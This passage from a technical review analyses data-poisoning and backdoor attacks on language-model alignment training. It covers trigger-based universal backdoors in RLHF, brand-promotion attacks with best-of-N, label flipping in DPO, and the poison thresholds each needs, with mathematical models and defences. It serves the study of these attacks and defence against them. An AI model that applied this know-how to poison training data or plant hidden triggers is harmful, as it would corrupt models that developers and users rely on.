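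A gap between learned preferences and actual answers can also appear without a separate reward model, because learning to rank one stored answer above another doesn't guarantee that a model will write either. DPO seems to need less poison than PPO, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found this gap in DPO-trained models too. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, the models gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they produced the attacker's behaviour much less reliably on new prompts.

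### Did reinforcement make the backdoor universal?

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with SFT alone, on the same datasets with 5% and 10% poison that had been enough to install a backdoor with PPO. The SFT models didn't acquire a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning was responsible for the generalization, though RLHF needed a lot of poison to achieve it in this experiment.

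Later experiments suggest that conclusion is too broad. Souly et al. and Sanderson et al. used tens of poisoned demonstrations to make newer models comply with harmful requests that were not in the training data. A harmful backdoor learned through SFT can evidently generalize under some conditions, with far fewer than the roughly 2,100 poisoned examples that failed here.

The poisoned answers may explain much of the difference. The later studies paired triggered requests with plainly harmful answers, alongside examples of refusals. Rando and Tramèr used whichever answer an HH-RLHF annotator had ranked lower, and that answer isn't always harmful. One pair that Sanderson and colleagues reproduce from the dataset is about people's reasons for refusing a vaccine, and neither answer would help anyone do harm. SFT trains the model on only the lower-ranked answer, which may look ordinary. A reward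 model is trained on the difference between the two answers, so it can learn a weak tendency towards harm from many noisy pairs.

The tests also differed. Souly and colleagues tested within one benchmark, while Rando and Tramèr were looking for a backdoor that worked on new topics. Reinforcement learning may still help a backdoor generalize further, but their comparison doesn't show that a universal backdoor requires it.

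### What the 5% threshold assumes

The attack relies on the annotator's prompts being reused in the reinforcement learning stage, and on the same person writing a prompt and ranking its answers. Anthropic collected its data this way. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one annotator write each prompt and another rank the answers, which would stop a lone attacker from mislabeling prompts that contain the trigger.

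They also assume that nobody checks the labels. A filter for harmful prompts wouldn't help, because developers collect such prompts to train the model to handle them safely. A second annotator who re-ranked a sample of pairs might notice that one colleague's rankings were often reversed, though honest annotators disagree often enough that a few false labels would be hard to spot.

Whether an attacker could realistically poison 5% of the preference data depends on who supplies the data. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had shared the ranking equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the data, so two of them would have had to work together to reach 5%. Someone who supplies a whole dataset faces no such limit. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for an annotator.

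The simulation also differed from a real annotation job because the stored answers came from Anthropic's models, not the LLaMA-2 models under attack, so the simulated attacker couldn't adapt prompts to the target's weaknesses. The resulting assistants were also crude. In the printed samples, models trained without poison sometimes answered harmful requests with only "Sorry, what?", and models trained on 10% poison answered two untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis. Evasive answers like these get full credit in an average harmlessness score, so "harmlessness preserved" doesn't mean the assistant would have passed for a normal one.

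The main experiments also used poisoned SFT data, which is the most important complication. Rando and Tramèr say that the attack works without it, but Sanderson and colleagues found in 2026 that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. The 5% figure is therefore better read as the result of one pipeline than as a general threshold.

### When reinforcement amplifies the poison

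Baumgärtner and colleagues found that best-of-N training could make a rare behaviour nearly universal. They ran 24 attacks on an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, one for each combination of six targets (companies or groups), two goals (praise or criticism) and two datasets (HH-RLHF and SHP). They counted an attack as successful if the share of replies that mentioned the target with the intended sentiment rose over the three rounds of training and ended at 10% or more. Eighteen attacks succeeded, 11 of the 12 that aimed for praise and 7 of the 12 that aimed for criticism. The table shows the percentage of replies with the intended mention in five of the attacks.

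| Goal and dataset | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise Coca-Cola, HH-RLHF | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| Praise refugees, HH-RLHF | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Criticize Shell, HH-RLHF | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 |
| Criticize Pfizer, HH-RLHF | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Criticize Shell, SHP | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Simple arithmetic explains how the increase can be so fast. If each answer has a probability $p$ of containing the wanted mention, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains it is

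$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance is 28%, and with $p$ at 5.3% it is 82%. If the poisoned reward model then wrongly picks that answer, the answer becomes a poisoned demonstration in the next round of SFT. That round raises $p$, so the next set of 32 answers is even more likely to contain the mention.

The attack can fail at either step. It succeeded whenever the SFT model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the poisoned answer above the originally preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. But a strongly poisoned reward model wasn't enough by itself. In the SHP attack meant to elicit criticism of Shell, the reward model scored the poisoned answer higher 91.6% of the time, yet the share of critical replies fell from 5.3% to 3.0%.

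Baumgärtner and colleagues infer from these figures that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean assistant already mentions fairly often. That is plausible, but they derived both thresholds after the fact, from runs in which they poisoned both the reward model and the demonstrations, so the data can't show how a poisoned reward model would perform after clean SFT.

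### Would separating the two datasets help?

Developers could use different sources for SFT data and reward-model data, so that one poisoned dataset can't corrupt both. To estimate the effect, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the answers written by their poisoned assistants. After SFT and the first round of best-of-N, the clean model seldom ranked an answer with the attacker's desired mention first, although such answers were available. It often ranked them first only after most of the answers contained the mention.

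This supports keeping the sources separate, but the test is indirect because the researchers didn't train the assistant any further on the clean reward model's choices. If they had, the clean reward model would probably have discarded most of the poisoned answers in the first round, and the assistant might never have reached the point where nearly every answer was poisoned. The defence could therefore work better than the later rounds suggest.

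It could also work less well on other data. On SHP, even the clean reward models scored the poisoned answers above the originally preferred ones in 62% to 67% of pairs, perhaps because a language model wrote the poisoned answers and Reddit users wrote the originals. A clean reward model can select answers that promote a brand because they are polished, even if it doesn't favour the brand. The test also did not cover the opposite arrangement, with clean demonstrations and a poisoned reward model. Separate sources offer little protection if the attacker can contribute to both.

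### Why did the studies disagree?

In all three studies, more reinforcement could help the attacker, but the studies differed in how easily the poisoned behaviour took hold. Baumgärtner and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement strengthened the planted behaviour, whereas Rando and Tramèr found their assistants surprisingly resistant. More passes of PPO made the answers of Wang and colleagues' RankPoison assistant even longer, and a second pass made Rando and Tramèr's 3% backdoor work.

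| Study | Poisoned pairs | Share of which dataset | Poison in SFT? | Reinforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | About 2,130 | 5% of 42,500 harmlessness pairs | Yes | PPO | Universal backdoor; none at 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | About 16,500 | 5% of 330,000 pairs | No | PPO | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 2,000 | 4.6% of 44,000 pairs | Yes | Three rounds of best-of-32 | 10 of 12 attacks succeeded |
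| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | 3,500 | 1% of 349,000 pairs | Yes | Three rounds of best-of-32 | 8 of 12 attacks succeeded |
| Entezami and Naseh | About 390 | 6% of 6,192 pairs | No | PPO | Answers shifted towards hate speech, by a clean reward model's scores |

The amount of poisoned data needed probably depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker is targeting. Answers vary in length, so a reward for length gives the model something to learn from on every prompt. Harmful compliance is rarer, and the rest of the harmlessness data trains the model to avoid it. Theoretical bounds support this: in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attacker must add to a preference dataset. With a KL penalty, the number depends on the strength of the penalty and on how far the target behaviour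 is from that of the reference model. Their proofs assume simplified models and an attacker who knows the whole training setup, so the bounds are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

A trigger makes the attacker's task harder because it limits how often training can reward the planted behaviour. An untriggered preference for a brand or for length affects every prompt. In the successful runs of the universal backdoor, training could reward the planted behaviour on only about 5% of prompts, and the assistant had to learn to behave safely on all the others. The triggered version of RankPoison was easier to plant because its trigger was a common question form that already appeared throughout the dataset.

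The algorithms also differ. Best-of-N trains directly on the top answer, however small its lead, while PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples and has a KL penalty to limit drift. This could explain why the brand attacks grew so quickly, but it can't explain why Wang and colleagues' results differ from Rando and Tramèr's, since both teams used PPO.

Poisoned SFT doesn't explain that contrast either. RankPoison worked after clean SFT, while the universal backdoor failed at 4% even though its poison had also gone into SFT. But the demonstrations were probably essential to the brand attacks, because they taught the assistant to produce mentions that the reward model could then select. Reinforcement may strengthen such learned behavior even without a corrupted reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports amplification when the attacker can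 poison only the training before reinforcement.

Results on the two largest datasets suggest that success also depends on how much of the text the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues swapped about 3,300 labels in a dataset of 330,000 pairs and got no increase in length. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 and succeeded in 8 of 12 attacks. Both poisoned about 1% of the pairs, but Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote new answers and also placed 2,000 of them among the demonstrations, while Wang and colleagues' RankPoison attack could only relabel existing answers.

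## Why does on-policy reinforcement dilute poisoned rewards?

On-policy reinforcement trains a model only on answers it has just written, so a false reward has no effect until the model happens to write an answer that earns it. A poisoned demonstration can take effect sooner because it supplies the answer. This difference probably explains much of why Rando and Tramèr could almost completely reverse a reward model with 4% poisoned data and still get an assistant that ignored the trigger. The mathematics behind this effect is simple, and experiments on ordinary training support it, but the effect's role in poisoning is still mostly an inference.

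### A model with two possible answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, an ordinary one and a planted one. It gives the planted answer with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a single adjustable number. If the planted answer is in the demonstration data, SFT pushes $z$ up with strength $1-p$, as it does the score of a single demonstrated token.

Now suppose instead that a poisoned reward model scores the planted answer $\Delta$ points above the ordinary one. Reinforcement raises the expected reward, which is a constant plus $p\Delta$, so its push on $z$ is

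$$\frac{d}{dz}(p\Delta) = p(1-p)\Delta$$

With $p = 0.001$ and a reward gap of 1, SFT pushes toward the planted answer with strength 0.999 and reinforcement with strength 0.000999, a thousand times less. Reinforcement has an extra factor of $p$ because the model writes the planted answer only once in a thousand attempts, and the reward counts only on that attempt.

The same factor appears in models with billions of weights. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the reward is 0 or 1, the gradient of the log-probability of success equals the ordinary reinforcement gradient divided by $p$. Success here means producing any answer that earns the reward, such as any answer recommending a Norvel laptop. A demonstration instead raises the probability of one particular text, so the ratio is only approximate for a real poisoned demonstration.

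SFT's push on unlikely answers is limited. In the two-answer model, it never exceeds 1, and the thousandfold difference arises because reinforcement's push shrinks almost to nothing. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites SFT as a kind of reinforcement in which each demonstrated answer has a weight of one divided by its probability, and warns that this weight becomes excessively large when the probability is low. But *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the large weight cancels out on average, because the model would rarely sample such an answer.

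The difference narrows as $p$ grows, so reinforcement doesn't need a thousand times as much training overall. The table treats training as a continuous process with a reward gap of 1 and assumes that both methods keep training on the same prompt at the same rate. Its time units are arbitrary.

| Starting $p$ | SFT's push | Reinforcement's push | Time for SFT to reach 50% | Time for reinforcement to reach 50% | Chance that at least one of eight answers is the planted one |
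|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 5.6 | 108 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 13 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | – | 99.6% |

Reinforcement takes about 130 times as long as SFT when the starting probability is 0.1%, and nearly all of that time is spent on the first small increases in probability. It takes only about four times as long when the starting probability is 10%.

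### Slow even with perfect information

Reinforcement would start slowly even if it didn't have to rely on samples. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with small classifiers that had few enough possible outputs to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each classifier to spread its guesses over several labels for each example, then chose one label as correct. Reinforcement learned the correct label without difficulty if it was already among the classifier's guesses. Otherwise, reinforcement failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward.

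Razin and colleagues also proved more generally that the expected reinforcement gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the rewards for the model's answers become nearly equal, even if those rewards are low. In the two-answer model, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.03 when $p$ is 0.001 and the gap $\Delta$ is 1. For a simplified linear model, they showed that reinforcement's training time grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, which is about 1,000 here. SFT's training time grows at most with the logarithm of $1/\sigma$, which is about 3.5.

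The proof also covers PPO. Adam, the optimizer most developers use, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the total gradient of a batch. A prompt whose answers all earn the same reward still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts. Answers to a triggered prompt could easily all earn the same reward, since a model with thorough safety training refuses nearly all such prompts in much the same way.

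Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, though only in small ones from 2019 and 2020. Three of their seven text-generation tasks had many prompts on which the model's answers all earned similarly low rewards. On one of these, NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the average test reward was 0.12 with reinforcement alone and 0.54 when SFT came first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more varied answers and rewarding variety did not improve the training reward.

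After SFT with 1% of the demonstrations and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The study didn't involve poisoning or reward models trained on human preferences, but it suggests that a few demonstrations could make an otherwise ineffective reward work. This fits the finding by Sanderson and colleagues that a poisoned reward model barely affected an assistant after clean SFT but did affect larger models after poisoned SFT.

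### What the sampler never finds

In practice, reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from a few answers per prompt. If the model writes the planted answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight answers is the planted one is $1-(1-p)^8$, as in best-of-N training. That is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.001 and 57% when $p$ is 0.1. At the lower rate, the model would write an average of 1,000 answers, or 125 groups of eight, before it produced the planted one. When a group doesn't contain the planted answer, the poisoned reward has no effect on what the model learns from that group.

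GRPO partly compensates for the rarity of successes. Its original version divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a success more weight when few other answers succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the weight on a successful answer as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the probability of success. This is about 32 when $p$ is 0.001. In the two-answer model, this would raise reinforcement's push from 0.001 to 0.032.

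However, that formula uses the true value of $p$, which can't be measured from a small group. If one answer out of eight earns the reward, its weight is only 2.6. Since more than 99% of groups contain no planted answer, the average push is about 0.0026. SFT's push is still nearly 400 times as strong, so the division helps much less with a small group than the formula suggests.

### The optimum may favour an answer that training never reaches

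The KL penalty determines where reinforcement would end if it ran to completion. Write $p_0$ and $z_0$ for the starting values of $p$ and $z$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. In the two-answer model, the slope of the penalized objective is

$$p(1-p)\big[\Delta - \beta(z-z_0)\big]$$

It reaches zero when $z = z_0 + \Delta/\beta$. Since $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of the planted answer, the optimum is

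$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

This is the two-answer version of the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derived for RLHF. The penalty limits how far the planted answer can eventually spread, but it doesn't cause the slow start, because the penalty term is zero when training begins at $z = z_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ controls how quickly training reaches that limit.

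The outcome of training can be very different from the optimum. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), a study of forgetting described below, used rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. With those settings, the optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the starting model gives a planted answer one time in a million, and only that answer earns a reward of 1, the model at the optimum would give it 99.8% of the time.

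But if training uses 2,000 triggered prompts and the model writes eight answers to each, it writes only 16,000 answers. At the starting rate, the chance that any of them is the planted answer is 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of runs, the planted answer never appears, so the false reward can't reinforce it and it stays as rare as it was.

The two-answer model probably exaggerates the obstacle for behaviours that come in degrees. Real reward models can give many answers different scores, and training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. A slightly less cautious answer might earn a slightly higher score, and reinforcing it might make even less cautious answers more likely. This may be why Wang and colleagues could lengthen answers even after clean SFT. The two-answer model fits an invented brand name better, because the name has no halfway version.

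### Other explanations for the 5% threshold

Rando and Tramèr didn't report how often their assistants gave harmful answers to triggered prompts before reinforcement. Their results therefore can't show directly that the universal backdoor needed 5% poison because those answers were rare. Several other explanations are possible, and some could be true at the same time as this one.

Rando and Tramèr's results don't fit well with their hypothesis that RLHF resists poison because it already copes with noisy labels from honest annotators, who often disagree. If tolerance of noise were the main protection, it should have protected the reward model, which learns from the labels. But the reward model was already close to a complete reversal at 4% poisoning. The false labels also followed a consistent rule, since every triggered pair was reversed, and a model can learn a rule like that more easily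 than random disagreement.

Small reward margins are a more plausible cause of the threshold, since the margins in favour of harmful answers grew with the poison fraction. In the two-answer model, doubling the gap $\Delta$ doubles reinforcement's push and squares the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.3, increasing the gap from 0.5 to 2 points raises this factor from about 5 to nearly 800. Two reward models with similar accuracy could therefore produce very different assistants. Rando and Tramèr measured the growth in margins but didn't vary the margins while keeping everything else fixed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether small margins caused the threshold.

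Reinforcement may also have used too few triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr expected more of them to help the model discover the rewarded behaviour, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the model writes one answer per prompt and one triggered answer in a thousand is harmful. One pass over 212 triggered prompts has only a 19% chance of producing any harmful answer, compared with 88% for 2,130 prompts. This is another consequence of rare sampling, since the number of prompts would matter much less if harmful answers were common. Rando and Tramèr's experiment can't separate the effect of adding triggered prompts from that of the extra false labels.

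Stopping training too early is the explanation with the most direct support, because a second pass of PPO made the 3% backdoor work. But that backdoor was still weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, so training time can't be the only cause. Larger reward margins at 5% could account for the rest, because they strengthen the update from each harmful answer the model samples.

A decisive experiment would keep the poisoned reward model and prompts fixed and vary only how often the starting assistant gives the planted answer. Sanderson and colleagues come closest by comparing clean and poisoned SFT. But poisoned SFT may also teach the model to treat the trigger as meaningful, which could make later learning easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

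### Reinforcement also changes less of the model

Studies of forgetting provide indirect evidence that on-policy training stays close to what a model already does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and GRPO, using different settings and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction-following. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar performance but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

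The amount of forgetting was closely related to how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. This distance was measured by KL divergence, averaged over the original model's answers, which is the opposite direction from the KL penalty. A curve fitted to this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. No measure of weight changes explained more than 58% in the image experiment.

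Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task to find out why GRPO changed the models less. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that used fixed answers from elsewhere, including wrong answers to avoid, behaved much like SFT. Whether the model had written the answers therefore mattered more than whether training also penalized bad ones.

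They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if several ways of answering earn full reward, reinforcement converges to the one closest to the starting model. So if a corrupted grader gives full marks to both the planted answer and ordinary answers, reinforcement does not push the model to replace the ordinary ones. For the poison to work, the grader has to score ordinary answers lower than the planted one.

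Chen and colleagues found a similar difference using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge (MMLU) and a number puzzle called Countdown. SFT used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GRPO used the model's own answers. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

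| Model and new task | Gain, SFT | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

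Chen and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty limited forgetting. Removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without GRPO's group comparison, improved performance on the new task less but also caused little forgetting. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but replacing them with newly written answers at the start of each pass over the data mostly prevented it. The protection therefore came mainly from training on the model's own recent answers.

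The two teams disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. SFT on the larger model's answers sometimes moved a model further than SFT on the model's own answers but caused less forgetting. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was very far from the starting one. The difference between on-policy and other training is therefore better supported than any single explanation of it.

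### Does less forgetting mean less poisoning?

Neither study involved poisoned rewards, so applying their results to poisoning is an inference. On-policy training often changed the rewarded behaviour a great deal but had little effect on abilities that the reward didn't measure. On Countdown, GRPO raised Llama's score by 60.4 points, more than twice as much as SFT did, with no average loss elsewhere. If a model can sample the answer that a poisoned reward favours, reinforcement might plant the behaviour just as thoroughly while leaving everything else intact, so ordinary benchmarks would give the developer little warning.

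Training a model on its own answers does not in itself protect against poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training to make some rare brand mentions nearly universal, even though it resembles the method that regenerates the answers at each pass, which largely prevented forgetting.

Training that changes a model only slightly may also leave an earlier backdoor in place. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to train Qwen and Mistral models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The further the mathematics training moved a model's answers, the lower its safety score fell, although larger models lost less. A planted behaviour might fade in the same way, so training that moves the model less might erase less of it. But this can't be a general rule, because clean PPO reduced harmful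 compliance almost to zero in Sanderson and colleagues' models, which had been poisoned during SFT.

### Once the answer is common, reinforcement amplifies it

The factor that slows reinforcement at first speeds it up later. As in best-of-N training, each increase in $p$ makes the planted answer appear more often in the next samples, so in the two-answer model the push grows until $p$ reaches 50%.

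Mroueh proved a version of this for GRPO with a KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1. If the starting model has any chance of success and each round of training finds its best solution, the process has a stable end point where the probability of success is higher than at the start. Under his formula, an answer that starts at 10% probability ends at about 45% when $\beta$ is 1, and at almost 100% when $\beta$ is 0.3. Mroueh was writing about correct answers, but the proof uses only the reward, so it applies equally to any behaviour that a corrupted checker marks as correct. By assuming that each round finds its best solution, the proof leaves out the sampling problem that keeps very rare answers from being reinforced.

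Without a KL penalty, even a small bias in the scores can eventually dominate a model's outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself drives a model towards a few favoured outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this. In the two-answer model without a penalty, any positive reward gap eventually pushes $p$ towards 1, although a gap of 0.1 takes ten times as long as a gap of 1. Dropping the penalty, as the Olmo 3 developers did, therefore matters most for biases that a model already expresses.

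Better reinforcement algorithms could also reduce the dilution. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* averages over only the successful answers in a group, so rare successes have more effect on training. *ANCORA* (2026) explains that, in a closely related method, a single success among eight answers counts eight times as much as it would if all eight were averaged. In the two-answer model, the average push becomes SFT's push multiplied by the chance of sampling the planted answer at least once. With $p$ at 0.001 and eight answers, this multiplier is about 0.008 instead of 0.001, and the push approaches SFT's full strength as the model writes more answers per prompt.

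Developers have good reason to adopt such methods. In mathematics, the new method needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same success rate when a perfect checker identified the correct answers. The researchers tested it only with unpoisoned rewards, but the calculation is the same for poisoned ones. A pipeline that learns quickly from rare correct answers would therefore probably also learn quickly from rare planted answers.

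## Is direct training on preferences easier to poison?

DPO should be easier to poison than reinforcement learning, at least when the planted behaviour is rare, but experiments support this only in part. DPO trains the assistant on stored pairs of answers, so a false preference can change the assistant before it has ever written the planted answer. Yet when researchers flipped randomly chosen preference pairs, DPO needed about as much poison as PPO, and in a direct comparison poison worked far better in SFT than in DPO. A model can also learn through DPO to rank the attacker's answer first and still seldom write it.

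### How a stored pair moves the model

In the notation of the earlier losses, DPO minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss replaces each answer's learned score in the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The same $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF.

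In the model with two possible answers, suppose a poisoned pair marks the planted answer as better. The planted answer has probability $p=\sigma(z)$, and $z$ starts at $z_0$. The expression inside the outer $\sigma$ is then $\beta(z-z_0)$, and the push on $z$ is

$$-\frac{dL_{\text{DPO}}}{dz} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(z-z_0)\big)$$

When training begins, $z=z_0$, so DPO's push is $\beta/2$ regardless of how likely the planted answer is at the start, or 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1. For an answer that starts at a probability of 0.1%, this first push is 50 times as strong as reinforcement's and a twentieth as strong as SFT's.

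On the time scale used earlier for this model, DPO would take about 169 units to raise the planted answer from 0.1% to 50%, compared with 8 for SFT and 1,013 for reinforcement. From a start of 10%, though, DPO would take 47 units and reinforcement 13. DPO is therefore faster than reinforcement only for answers that the model starts out rarely giving. The exact figures are unreliable because common optimizers rescale gradients, which cancels much of the effect of a small $\beta$.

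*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* notes that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum for the same preferences. However, DPO reaches it by training on fixed text, as SFT does.

A real model has many more than two answers to choose from, but DPO's loss depends only on how likely the two stored answers are relative to each other. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the rejected answer rarer. Suppose each stored answer starts at 0.1% and other answers make up the remaining 99.8%. If training makes the planted answer about seven times as likely and the rejected one about seven times less likely, the planted answer becomes 55 times as likely as the rejected one, but the model still writes it only 0.7% of the time.

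### The 0.5% result

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack on the same harmlessness pairs, using DPO instead of PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families, all now at least two years old. They found that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, was enough to make the models give harmful answers, whereas the attack on PPO needed at least 4%.

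The 0.5% figure applies only to an attacker who can pick the pairs using a copy of the target model trained on the clean data. The table shows how harmful GPT-4 judged the Llama 2 model's answers to triggered prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | Random pairs, 2 passes | Chosen pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Chosen pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
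| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes over the data, poisoning 0.5% of it with selected pairs had the same effect as poisoning 4% with random pairs. After two passes, the selected pairs had almost no effect. Rando and Tramèr chose their pairs at random and mostly ran a single pass of PPO, so the comparison between 0.5% and 4% changes the algorithm, the choice of pairs and the amount of training all at once. On the Mistral model, poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs had only about a third of the effect of poisoning 1%, as measured by a clean reward model.

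When the poisoned pairs are chosen at random, the comparison is much fairer and the difference largely disappears. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both DPO and PPO needed about 4% to 5% of the data to be poisoned. This counts against the idea that PPO's threshold arose because harmful answers were rare in the model's own samples. If that had been the main obstacle, DPO should have needed much less poison, since it doesn't sample.

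The quality of the pairs may have limited both methods, since HH-RLHF's lower-ranked answers often aren't harmful. The large gain from choosing pairs fits this explanation. If it is right, DPO and PPO might not tie when an attacker writes plainly harmful answers.

Rando and Tramèr also tried choosing which pairs to poison by the size of the reward gap between the two answers, but this didn't make their PPO attack more efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages, first fitting a reward model and then training against it, protect it from this kind of selection. They may be right, but nobody has ruled out a better way of choosing pairs for PPO.

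An annotator without access to the target model would struggle to use the DPO version of the attack, because the most influential pairs vary between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma had a 22% overlap in their top 0.5%, so an attacker could sometimes use another model to find some of the target's influential pairs.

### Why a trigger makes the attack cheaper

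Poisoning was far harder without a trigger. In the Mistral experiments, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the pairs, even when they chose them carefully, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. They regard such an attack as impractical.

The two-answer model suggests why. If a share $q$ of the pairs about a prompt prefer the planted answer and the rest prefer the ordinary one, DPO settles where

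$$z = z_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The planted answer becomes more likely only if $q$ is above one half. An attacker without a trigger needs more poisoned pairs than honest pairs about similar prompts. With a trigger, the poisoned pairs may be the only ones that contain it, so $q$ is close to 1 on those prompts even if poisoned pairs are a tiny share of the dataset.

The formula also helps explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues found the Llama 2 model easier to poison at a lower $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ weakens the initial gradient but lets the model move further from its starting point. They trained with an optimizer that rescales gradients, so the weaker gradient probably did little to hinder the attack.

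### The same poison in 22 models

How much poison DPO needs also depends heavily on the model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues ran one pass of DPO on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. In 3% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, or about 4,800, they added a trigger to the prompt and had another AI model work one of four targets (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the preferred answer. They used only clean data for SFT.

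Attack success, averaged over the four targets, ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Llama-3-8B alone scored 5.6 for Tesla and 86.1 for Trump, and its Tesla score ranged from 5 to 97 depending on the trigger. A threshold measured on one model with one trigger is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for another model or trigger.

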